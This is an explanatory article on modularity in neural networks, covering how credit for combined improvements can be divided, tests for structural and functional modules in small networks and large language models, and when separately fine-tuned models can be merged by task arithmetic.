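# Modularity in neural networks: when parts can be combined, and when credit for a gain cannot be divided among them

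## What does it mean for a network or a gain to be the sum of its parts?

Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of parts that people can separate, change and recombine. Software engineers divide programs into modules so that one team can rewrite the payment code without touching the search code. Two common practices in work on neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, rely on the same idea. Engineers build systems out of parts, such as by adding together models that different teams trained or placing a language model inside a program that supplies it with tools. Researchers also divide up the credit for an improvement, reporting how much came from better data and how much from a better design. Both practices are simplest when the parts do not affect how the others work.

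### Networks, weights and training

A neural network consists of many small computing units. According to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. For example, with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, and a bias of 0.5, the total is 0.87, and a common S-shaped function turns that into an output of 0.70. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so the whole network is a chain of functions.

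A training algorithm sets the network's weights. It compares the network's output with the desired output, works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. Nothing in the procedure requires a particular group of weights to keep to a particular job. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) summarises the usual two stages of training as pre-training on vast amounts of raw data and then fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task with far fewer examples.

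Networks are worth building because of the non-linear function. A weighted sum on its own is additive, so the effect of changing one input does not depend on the other inputs. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single unit that adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two layers of non-linear units can compute it, because the layers let the effect of one input depend on another. This dependence also makes it risky to assume that the parts of a network simply add up.

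### What counts as a module

A module is a part of a system that does an identifiable job and that someone can use, change or replace with little effect on the rest. Pfeiffer and colleagues define modularity as a correspondence between strongly interconnected components and the functions they perform. They illustrate its benefit with Guaraní, a South American language for which researchers had no annotated data for parsing grammar. The researchers trained one module on Guaraní and another on parsing, then combined them to parse Guaraní.

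The definition contains two properties, and a network can have one without the other. A network is structurally modular if its connections are dense inside each group of units and sparse between groups. It is functionally modular if each part does one job, can do it without much help from other parts, and can do it again in another setting. Structural modularity is much easier to measure. The usual statistic, Q, compares the number of connections inside groups with the number that random wiring would produce, and for two groups of equal size it runs from 0 to 0.5.

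A network can be wired in distinct modules without those modules specialising in different functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this in a small network with two halves of 100 neurons, each densely connected internally. Each half received an image of one handwritten digit, and the network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other if not. The halves therefore needed to exchange only a single bit, and each could have specialised in reading its own digit. They varied the fraction of possible connections between the halves and applied three measures of specialisation. On two of them, specialisation began to rise only when Q, a measure of how modular the wiring is, passed 0.49, which means that fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections existed. The third measure rose earlier, though not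 by much until Q was about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, which most people would call strongly modular, the halves could show little or no specialisation.

Béna and Goodman (2025) repeated their earlier work with smaller modules and more architectures in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They again found that moderate structural modularity was not enough to produce specialisation, which also depended on how separable the features of the environment were and how tightly the network's neurons and connections were limited. These experiments on toy networks show that modular structure can fail to produce modular function, but they do not estimate how often this happens in a large language model.

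Function can also be modular when neither the wiring nor the individual neurons show it. The standard test, double dissociation, comes from neuroscience: damage to one part impairs task 1 and spares task 2, and damage to another part does the reverse. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) applied this test to networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks and scored how cleanly two of the tasks separated. In one type of network, assigning neurons to tasks and silencing each set gave a score of 0.00. When they instead looked for combinations of neurons to silence, in effect rotating the axes used to describe the network's activity, the score rose to 0.37. It reached 0.47 when they allowed a more flexible transformation than a rotation. So a module can consist of combinations of neurons rather than a set of individual ones, and a test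 may fail to find it only because it used the wrong axes.

None of these tests gives a plain yes or no, and the most useful account of the middle ground is Simon's (1962) *The Architecture of Complexity*. It describes nearly decomposable systems, in which interactions among the subsystems are weak but not negligible. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those within a room have nearly the same temperature after several hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is uniform throughout the building. Simon concluded that each subsystem in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. One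 thermometer per room is then enough to follow the building's temperature.

A table of coefficients gives the rate at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Whether a system is nearly decomposable depends on how small ε has to be for the purpose at hand. Simon conceded that very few conceivable systems meet the condition, but thought that such systems are common in nature. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of the paper, found this a little optimistic because the connections that cut across the hierarchy are non-linear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. The objection has some force for neural networks, since training does not limit ε unless the designer adds a constraint.

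### Combining parts and dividing credit

People often confuse two questions about a system's parts: whether they can be combined into something that works, and whether the performance of the whole can be divided among them.

Even when parts can be combined, it may be impossible to divide credit for the result among them. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, reprinted from 1974), by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, gives a simple example. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, one can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd, and there is no fact about what percentage of the wall the mortar-mixer built. Yet the second pair is, if anything, more modular, because each man has a distinct job and could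 be replaced by another man with the same trade.

Simon's paper contains another case, though he used it for a different purpose. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, in about 500 tries on average. The burglar can set each dial of the defective safe independently of the others, but the door opens only when all ten are right, so no dial can be credited with a tenth of the opening.

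Scientists usually get around Lewontin's problem by asking how much of the variation in height across a population goes with genetic differences, rather than how much of one man's height came from his genes. Lewontin objected that this is a different question. The share assigned to genes depends on which genes and environments are common in that population, and it can change completely when they do. Similarly, if we compared twenty language models trained on nearly identical data, data would account for almost none of the spread in their scores, even though none of the models could do anything without it.

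Philosophers still disagree about whether causes contribute in degrees. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) examined the question in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, using their own article as the test case. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) defend degrees in *Degrees of Token Causality*, arguing in part that people reason about particular causes this way and that scientists learn useful things by doing so. An engineer deciding where to spend next year's budget doesn't have to settle the dispute, but does have to put a number on contributions, which requires a stated baseline and measure.

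### Interaction

Suppose a team has two possible improvements, A and B, and some measure of performance y. It can test four versions of the system: with neither improvement, with A only, with B only, and with both. The effect of A alone is y(A) − y(neither), the effect of B alone is y(B) − y(neither), and the joint effect is y(A,B) − y(neither). Subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect leaves the interaction:

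y(A,B) − y(A) − y(B) + y(neither)

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) gives the same expression for medical trials in which patients receive one treatment, the other, both or neither. The parts are additive if the expression equals zero, super-additive if it is positive (they achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects), and sub-additive if it is negative (they achieve less). The man mixing mortar and the man laying bricks are an extreme super-additive pair, because neither builds any wall alone and the interaction is therefore the entire wall. Two fixes for the same bug are sub-additive, because once either is in place the other adds nothing.

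*On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) gives an example in which the background risk of lung cancer is 1 per 1,000. One exposure adds 4 per 1,000 and a second adds 9, so people with both should have a risk of 14 per 1,000 if the effects add. Their risk is actually 35 per 1,000. The interaction accounts for the other 21, which is more than the 13 that the two exposures add separately.

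With an interaction that large, the size of a part's contribution depends on whether the other part is present when one measures it. Adding the first exposure to the background raises the risk by 4 cases per 1,000. Removing it from people who have both exposures lowers the risk by 25, from 35 to 10. The difference between those figures, 21, is the interaction. The effect of removing a part from the full system minus the effect of adding it to the bare one always equals the interaction. Researchers who study networks rely heavily on ablation, which means removing or neutralising one part and measuring what changes. For the two exposures, ablation gives effects of 25 and 30, which sum to 55, although the total excess risk is only 34. Adding each exposure alone gives 4 and 9, which sum to 13. Both pairs of figures are correct, but ablation counts the whole interaction in both parts' effects,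 while adding each part alone counts it in neither. Any scheme that makes the shares sum to 34 needs a rule for splitting the interaction, and Weitze (2025) notes that there is no single agreement on that rule.

### The choice of scale

The formula for interaction subtracts values of y, so the interaction depends on the units of y. Suppose a system solves 20% of a set of tasks with neither A nor B, 40% with either one alone, and 60% with both. Each part adds 20 percentage points and together they add 40, so the interaction is zero.

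Adding percentage gains is awkward, however, because a score cannot exceed 100%. If A and B had each raised the score from 20% to 70%, adding the gains would predict 120%. Statisticians often use odds instead, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and add their logarithms, which have no upper limit. A score of 20% is odds of 0.25 and a score of 40% is odds of about 0.67, so each part multiplies the odds by 2.67. Adding the two gains as logarithms is the same as multiplying 0.25 by 2.67 twice, which gives odds of 1.78, or a score of 64%. The observed 60% is slightly lower, so the parts are slightly sub-additive on this scale.

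Other scales are also reasonable. We could say that each part doubles the success rate, or that each part removes a quarter of the failures, which drop from 80% to 60%.

| What the parts are assumed to do | Predicted score with both | Verdict on the observed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Add percentage points | 60% | Additive |
| Add log-odds | 64% | Sub-additive |
| Multiply the success rate | 80% | Strongly sub-additive |
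| Multiply the failure rate | 55% | Super-additive |

The four scores are the same throughout, and each conclusion is correct on its own scale. Walter and Belo show more generally that the absence of interaction on one scale directly implies interaction on another. The lung cancer figures also depend on the scale. They are strongly super-additive as risks but less than multiplicative. The exposures alone multiply the background risk by 5 and by 10, which would predict 50 per 1,000 for both together, and the actual figure is 35.

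The differences in the table are also sometimes too small to detect. An interaction is calculated from four measurements, and the error in each adds to its uncertainty. If the benchmark has 100 tasks and the errors are independent, the standard error of the interaction in this example is a little over 9 percentage points, so a team could not tell 60% from 64% or 55%.

Geneticists have measured how much the choice of scale matters. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, looked for interactions between sex and genetic scores across 32 traits in UK Biobank, a large British health database. The interaction for height had a p-value of about 10⁻²⁹ in centimetres but was not statistically significant on a log scale. This is probably because genes change height by a percentage, and the same percentage is more centimetres in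 a taller person. Of the 188 significant interactions they found, 23% disappeared on a log scale and 46% on some scale from a wider family of transformations.

Some interactions between parts remain however the scores are rescaled. If A and B each raise the score whether or not the other is present, some rescaling that preserves the order of the scores will make their gains additive. If A helps on its own but hurts when B is present, no such rescaling can make them additive, because it cannot turn a loss into a gain. In XOR, for example, either input alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the second returns it to 0. A team that finds such a reversal has learnt something about its system. If the combined gain is merely smaller than the sum of the separate gains, the shortfall may come from the choice of scale, so the team should say which scale it used and why.

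Improvements to AI training are usually measured by their compute multiplier, the factor by which they cut the computation needed to reach a given performance. Suppose a model needs 600 units of computation. Improvement A has a multiplier of 2 and reduces this to 300, while improvement B has a multiplier of 3 and reduces it to 200. If the multipliers multiply, the two together reduce it by a factor of 6, to 100. The improvements are then additive on a log scale, because log 2 + log 3 = log 6. But they are heavily sub-additive in units of computation saved. A alone saves 300 units and B alone saves 400, which sum to 700, more than the model originally needed, while the two together save 500. If the two together instead needed 120 units, the joint multiplier would be 5, and the interaction on the log scale would be log 5 − log 6, a small negative number.

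## Do networks form modules on their own?

Ordinary training does not require a network to form modules, but modules could still appear as a by-product. Researchers have looked for them by mapping the connections in trained networks and by switching parts off. They have also worked out how specialisation develops in networks simple enough to analyse exactly.

### Scoring a network's wiring

The usual way to measure structural modularity is to treat the network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Each neuron is a node, and each connection is an edge that counts for more if the connection's weight is larger, whatever its sign. An algorithm divides the nodes into groups, and a formula scores the division. The most common score is Q, which the physicist Mark Newman popularised:

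Q = sum over groups of [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of edges in the graph, L is the number of edges inside the group, and d is the number of edge ends attached to the group's nodes. The first term is the share of edges inside the group. The second is the share expected there if edges joined nodes at random while every node kept its number of edges. In a weighted graph, sums of edge weights replace the counts.

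Two triangles joined by a single edge have six nodes and seven edges. If each triangle is a group, it contains three of the seven edges and seven of the 14 edge ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.179, to the modularity Q. The two contributions add up to 0.36. Moving one of the two linking nodes into the other triangle's group lowers Q to 0.12.

The main alternative is the normalised cut, or n-cut, for which a low score means a modular graph. For each group, it divides the weight of the edges that leave the group by the weight of all the edge ends in it, then adds up the results. Each triangle has one edge leaving and seven edge ends, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29, and the worse division scores 0.70. Dividing by group size matters because minimising only the weight of the cut edges tends to split off many tiny groups, as *GANC* (2011) explains. *Clusterability in Neural Networks*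 (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) relates the n-cut to a probability. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of its edge ends with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the chance that the edge leaves the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups, which for the triangles is 1 in 7.

Q has two well-known defects. A graph has so many possible divisions that some score well by chance, so an algorithm that searches for the highest Q will find apparent communities even in a graph with random wiring. Q also misses small groups in large graphs. Random wiring would put 3.5 edges between the two triangles, and there is only one, so Q is higher when they are kept apart. If the same two triangles, unchanged, are part of a larger network but have no edges to the rest of it, the expected number of edges between them is 49/2m, which drops below one when the network has 25 edges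 or more. The single real edge is then more than expected by chance, so merging the triangles raises Q.

Any score of this kind is also limited by the simplifications of the graph. If two neurons send the same signal to a third through weights of +1 and −1, the signals cancel, but the graph shows two strong connections.

### Clustering the weights

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify images of handwritten digits or clothing, and divided each network into 12 groups. To account for chance groupings, they made 50 copies of each trained network with the weights shuffled within each layer, clustered every copy, and compared the copies with the original. In some runs they also pruned the network by deleting most of its weights, or used dropout, which silences random neurons during training.

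Networks trained with dropout, or with no such measure, had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies. The gap was widest after both dropout and pruning, when the n-cut on handwritten digits was 8.35, against an average of 9.25 for the shuffled copies. This difference is modest. Dividing by 12, the number of groups, shows that about 70% of a typical group's edge weight crossed its boundary, against 77% after shuffling, so the groups were far less separate than Simon's well-insulated rooms.

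The effect was even smaller in larger networks. Six well-known image classifiers all scored better than at least 99% of their shuffled copies, but in ResNet-50, 34.4% of the weight crossed group boundaries, compared with 34.9% in its shuffled copies. In Inception-V3, only 24% crossed, but the share was the same in its shuffled copies, so the modularity came almost entirely from the architecture. The result also depended on the method. None of the small convolutional (image) networks beat its shuffled copies after pruning. When the team divided each of 40 of the original networks into two groups instead of 12, none of those beat its shuffled copies either.

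A control experiment with random images shows that clustering is weak evidence about function. Networks trained on 60,000 of these images with random labels could not learn the labels and became no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 images and no dropout, the networks memorised every label, and all ten became about as clusterable as networks trained on real images. Clustering therefore accompanies learning, even when the task has no meaningful subtasks for the clusters to perform. The study was first titled *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), but its later title refers to clusterability, which fits the evidence better.

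Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters matter to the network's performance. They silenced each cluster within a layer and compared the damage with that from silencing 19 random sets of the same number of neurons in that layer. More clusters were unusually important than chance would predict, but clusters were not always more important on average. The wiring can help researchers find groups worth examining, but it cannot establish that those groups are modules.

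### Testing for separate and reusable functions

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules by function instead of by wiring. They froze the weights of a trained network, gave each weight an on/off switch, and trained only the switches so that the network could still do one chosen task with as few weights as possible. The weights left on, called a mask, are the candidate module for that task.

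The team looked for specialisation, where different functions use different weights, and reuse, where the network uses the same weights whenever it needs the same function. Reuse is similar to a programmer writing an addition routine once and calling it from many places.

A network trained to either add or multiply two numbers, depending on an instruction, showed some specialisation. The masks, which select the weights used for each operation, overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the layers between. When researchers kept only the addition weights, a simple feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, tended to add the numbers even when instructed to multiply them.

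The researchers found almost no reuse. Networks that had to add two pairs of numbers learned addition separately for each pair. They received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to return a + b and c + d. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, so it could have used the same weights for both sums. After the researchers removed every weight that the first sum needed, accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. In a recurrent network, which processes its input in steps, accuracy was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second.

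The same problem appeared in a network that translated commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The team trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only on its own, while other verbs appeared in every combination. The mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for jumping. The network had evidently used those weights for particular combinations, although the rule for "twice" is the same for every verb.

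Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard because the same weights have to carry information to the right place and transform it. To use one adder for both sums, a network must first bring both pairs of numbers to the same location in the same format, and ordinary training does not favour this. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, partly solve this by applying the same weights at every position in a text, so they can process the first and the fiftieth word in the same way. But each layer usually has its own weights, so a model may still have to learn a function twice if it needs it in both an early and a late layer.

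A weakness of the mask method is that training the switches could assemble a working subnetwork that the full network does not use in that way. Removing a mask's weights gives more convincing evidence, because it shows directly what the rest of the network can do without them.

### Why one neuron serves several functions

All these methods look for modules made of particular neurons or weights. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and this can happen even when the functions it serves are separate.

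One cause is a shortage of neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features of the input. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane defined by the two neurons' outputs, 120 degrees from the others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. If only the first feature is present, the next layer reads it at a strength of 1. It reads the other two at −0.5, and a unit that turns negative numbers into zero removes those readings. If the first and second features are both present, each reads only 0.5. The two features therefore interact in the first feature's reading. Adding the second feature lowers that reading by 0.5 when the first is present, but has no effect on it when the first is absent. This causes little error overall if the features rarely occur together.

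Neurons can also mix quantities when there are enough neurons for each quantity to have its own. Suppose a network computes two independent quantities, A and B, and one neuron outputs A + B while another outputs A − B. The next layer can recover both quantities exactly by adding or subtracting the two outputs and halving the result. Silencing either neuron damages both functions, but subtracting the neurons' average from each of them removes A and preserves B. The network therefore has separate modules for A and B, but they are directions in its activity rather than individual neurons.

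The non-linear function affects how often this happens, because it acts on each neuron separately. In Saha and colleagues' networks with S-shaped tanh units, only 30% of neurons specialised in one of the two cognitive tasks, and the researchers had to rotate the axes to separate the tasks. In networks with softplus units, which flatten negative signals towards zero, 74% of neurons specialised, and silencing sets of neurons was enough to separate the tasks, with a score of 0.59.

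Saha and colleagues also looked for separate directions in large pre-trained models. In one vision model, they searched for one part of the activity that held an image's content and another that held its artistic style, then listed each image's nearest neighbours in each part. Neighbours shared the image's style 16 times as often in the style part as in the content part. When the team instead sorted individual neurons into two sets, the ratio was 1.1. Language models showed a similar separation of grammar from meaning. Unlike the tests on cognitive tasks, these tests are correlational. They show that the information is separable, but not that the model uses the two parts independently.

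Looking beyond single neurons therefore makes modules easier to find, but it also gives a researcher many more places to look. A flexible enough search could find a separation by chance, so it matters that Saha and colleagues tested the separation they found on data they had not used in the search.

### Why a modular design is not enough

*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically why training can fail to give each module a job, even when a designer builds separate modules into the network.

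In the simplest example, an agent has to reach one of eight objects. Each object has its own label and three features with two values each (large or small, square or circle, red or blue). The agent must output turns, which depend only on the object's features, and a memorised routine unique to that object. A network could work out the turns from either the features or the labels, but only using the features would also work for objects it has not seen.

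The network has to see all eight objects to learn the complete task, but it can learn what the features do from three suitable examples. Three randomly chosen examples are suitable 57% of the time, and four include a suitable set of three 91% of the time. Jarvis and colleagues count a network as generalising systematically if it learns this simpler, feature-based part of the task separately from the rest.

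They studied networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear function, because the course of training then has an exact solution. The correlations in the data divide into modes, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. If training starts from small weights, the strength of a mode at time t is

π(t) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) e^(−2λt/τ)]

where λ measures how strongly the mode's inputs and outputs vary together, δ measures how much its inputs vary, π₀ is its starting strength and τ sets the timescale. Each mode rises along an S-shaped curve from π₀ to λ/δ, and modes with a larger λ rise sooner. In one of their examples, where each object's label appears three times in the input, the three values of λ are about 1.24, 0.41 and 0.22. The network therefore learns the first mode about three times as fast as the second and almost six times as fast as the third.

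The fast mode causes the problem because it includes both an object's features and its label, which predict the correct turns equally well during training. The network therefore learns to rely on both. In this example, the equations imply that the trained network gets 8/11 of its signal for the turns from the features and 3/11 from the labels. Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network cannot completely separate the features from the labels on any dataset of this kind.

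Giving the turns and the memorised routines separate hidden layers solves only part of the problem. The routines no longer affect what the module for the turns learns, but the labels still reach it. It specialises fully only if it receives only the features and produces only the turns, so the designer must already know how the task divides. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module for recognising the colour red. If many of its training images contain a Ferrari logo, it will learn to rely partly on the logo.

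They checked the result in a non-linear image network that read three-digit numbers. It had to output each digit separately and classify the whole number into one of 1,000 categories. When the two tasks shared layers, the whole-number task interfered with the digit task. When each task had its own half of the network, the digit outputs had almost no error on new images, and no other output generalised as well.

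The proof, however, counts any leakage as failure. In the linear example with n features, the share of the signal that comes from the labels is 3/(2ⁿ + 3). That is 27% for three features but only 0.3% for ten, when there are 1,024 objects. A network can therefore fail this test and still be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, if the regularities in its data greatly outweigh the shortcuts. Whether real text meets that condition is an empirical question.

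### Tests in large language models

Some recent studies map functions in language models without intervening in the models. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) groups related skills and related components in the Llama and Vicuna models and compares the groups with labels for human cognitive functions. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model's neurons into 10, 15 or 20 modules and labels each one. Programming, mathematics and writing appeared in all three divisions, and a large programming module in the division into 10 split into narrower ones, such as code analysis and debugging, in the division into 20.

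Consistent labels are encouraging but correlational evidence. Neurons that are active during programming might respond to brackets and indentation without helping the model write correct code. The researchers also chose the number of modules in advance, and the algorithm would return that many groups whether or not the network was divided that way.

The strongest causal evidence comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 46 tasks and six models. For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of neurons they estimated mattered most. These sets overlapped heavily within each of four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) but little across domains. The researchers silenced each task's neurons and measured the effect on every other task. Silencing the neurons for one language task disrupted other language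 tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%, a ratio of about 44 to 1.

The models' answers showed the same separation. Without their language neurons, the models largely kept their ability to reason but made grammatical errors. Without their physical-reasoning neurons, they wrote well-formed sentences that reached wrong conclusions. This double dissociation, in models that nobody had designed to have these divisions, is the best reason to think that modules form spontaneously.

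But language was the most selective of the four domains, so the 44-to-1 ratio is the best case, not a typical one. The test also covered only the neurons most important to each task, so a network could produce this result with a few highly specialised neurons even if most of its computation were mixed.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) recorded which neurons contributed to a model's output on millions of prompts, linked neurons that repeatedly contributed together, and searched the resulting graph for communities. The researchers then intervened on the communities using new prompts, and found that one small community spread over several layers was both necessary and sufficient for a common linguistic behaviour. The communities accounted for a substantial fraction of prompts, which is better evidence of reuse than Csordás and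 colleagues found in small networks. Many prompts remained unexplained, either because the search missed some communities or because the computation involves too many neurons to form a small one.

Networks do develop specialised parts, so the case against spontaneous modularity is now that these parts may cover only some of what a network does, and that specialisation alone does not make a part a module. Silencing a group of neurons can show that the rest of the network works without it, but not that the group could be replaced or used in another network.

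## When can separately fine-tuned models be added together?

The change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights is another candidate for a module. If two teams fine-tune copies of the same model on different tasks, each gets a list of changes, one number per weight. An engineer can add both lists to the original model's weights without further training, and the result can often do both tasks.

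### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the method. Start with the weights of a fine-tuned model and subtract the weights of the base model it came from. The difference is the task vector, τ. Do the same for the second task, add the two vectors, multiply the sum by a scaling factor λ, and add the result to the base weights θ₀:

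θ_new = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, and the first team's training moves it to 0.54 while the second team's moves it to 0.47. The changes are +0.04 and −0.03, so with λ = 1 the merged model has 0.51. With λ = ½, the merged model is the average of the two fine-tuned models. Engineers usually choose λ by trying several values on data held back from training.

Ilharco and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text descriptions. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, such as recognising cars, traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits. They measured each combined model's accuracy on a task as a percentage of the accuracy of the model fine-tuned for that task. Models made by adding two task vectors averaged 98.9%, and the best model made by adding all eight reached 91.2%.

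These percentages slightly overstate how well the method works, because the base model could already do part of every task. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard repeated the eight-task test in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023). Adding the vectors raised the average accuracy of a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, from 48.4% to 71.4%. Ilharco and colleagues' specialists averaged 90.2%, so the merged model achieved about 55% of the specialists' gain over the base model. For the larger ViT-L/14, the share was about 70%.

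Task vectors can also be subtracted. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction.

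### Why changes to the weights can add up

A network's output is a non-linear function of its weights, so two changes need not add up. Over a short enough distance, however, any smooth function is nearly linear. A Taylor expansion around the base weights makes this precise:

f(θ₀ + τ) = f(θ₀) + g·τ + ½τᵀHτ + smaller terms

Here g lists how fast the output changes with each weight. H, the Hessian, is a table of how much each of those rates changes when another weight changes. If we put τ₁ + τ₂ in place of τ and group the terms, we get

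f(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(θ₀) + [g·τ₁ + ½τ₁ᵀHτ₁] + [g·τ₂ + ½τ₂ᵀHτ₂] + τ₁ᵀHτ₂ + smaller terms

The first bracket is the effect of the first task vector alone, and the second is the effect of the second task vector alone. The remaining term, τ₁ᵀHτ₂, is their interaction. The first-order terms always add, so the two tasks begin to affect each other only at second order.

A simple example is a network with two weights whose output is f = u·v, which equals 1 when u = 1 and v = 1. Raising either weight alone to 2 adds 1 to the output, so adding the two effects would give 3. Raising both actually gives 4, and the extra 1 is the interaction between the changes. If each weight rises only to 1.1, each change alone adds 0.1, so the predicted output is 1.2 and the actual output is 1.21. The separate effects are ten times smaller than before, but the interaction is a hundred times smaller, which is why small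 updates are easier to add.

The two changes in this example are perpendicular, since one alters only u and the other only v. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors are usually close to perpendicular too, except when the tasks are similar. Perpendicular vectors can still interfere, as the example shows, because the interaction depends on H as well as on the angle.

A popular method of fine-tuning, LoRA, contains the same kind of product. It freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to a weight matrix. If an engineer merges two LoRA models by adding their B matrices and their A matrices separately, the product is

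(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and the last two terms belong to neither task. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, therefore advise against merging the matrices separately. Adding the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ avoids those terms, although the network's other layers can still make the tasks interact.

Merging separately fine-tuned models sometimes works. *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) took weighted averages of the matrices from two LoRA models that had started from the same values. One was fine-tuned on RTE and the other on MNLI, tasks that both ask whether one sentence follows from another. The merged model scored 78.7% on RTE and 86.3% on MNLI, compared with 81.2% and 86.8% for the original models. This was an easy case, because the tasks are so similar that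 the MNLI model already scored 75.8% on RTE.

The number of interactions also grows quickly with the number of tasks, since every pair has its own cross term. Eight tasks make 28 pairs, and twenty make 190. In Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), adding eight task vectors to ViT-B/32 raised average accuracy by 22.5 percentage points over the base model, while adding twenty raised it by only 4.4 points.

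### Weight disentanglement

The effects of two task vectors can add exactly and still produce wrong answers. For example, the vector for reading digits might also raise the score for "truck" on every photo of a car, so adding it to the car vector could make the model label some cars as trucks. For two skills to combine safely, each task vector should leave the model's output unchanged on the other task's inputs.

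Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this property weight disentanglement. For every input x from task 1, and for the scaling factors α₁ and α₂ that the engineer might use, it requires

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁)

The same must hold with the two tasks swapped, and the output on inputs from neither task must match the base model's.

A network can be disentangled without being linear in its weights. For example, a network with weights u and v might output u² on digits and v³ on cars. Each weight affects only one task, so the tasks are disentangled, although neither output is linear in the weights. Conversely, a network that outputs u + v on both kinds of input is linear, but every change made for one task affects the other.

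Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the non-linear part of the network contributes to the merged model's performance. They replaced the fine-tuned network with its first-order approximation, f(θ₀) + g·τ, and inserted the ordinary task vectors. The single-task models became much less accurate, and the merged ViT-B/32's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. Earlier researchers had suspected that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network stays in its nearly linear region, in which case the replacement would have made little difference.

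Linearity did reduce the accuracy lost to interference. The linearised model kept 81.9% of its single-task accuracy after merging, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary network, but its specialists were weaker to begin with. The researchers then trained the first-order formula itself, a procedure called tangent-space fine-tuning, so that the specialists could adapt to being linear. The merged model reached 76.5% accuracy, about five points better than with ordinary fine-tuning. Crisostomi notes that a team has to choose this procedure before fine-tuning, so it cannot help with models that others have already trained in the usual way.

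Disentanglement also holds only over a limited range of scaling factors. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues counted how often the merged model's prediction differed from that of a model with only the relevant task vector added. Disagreements were rare near the base weights and became more common when the scaling factors exceeded 1. Networks with random weights did not show disentanglement, so pre-training must create it.

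A possible explanation is that pre-training produces different internal features for different tasks. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the linear approximation, tasks that rely on entirely separate features are disentangled. It also shows that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are almost all at right angles, as its theory predicts. This is weak evidence, because random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular too. Liu and colleagues accept that complete separation is rare in practice because tasks often share features.

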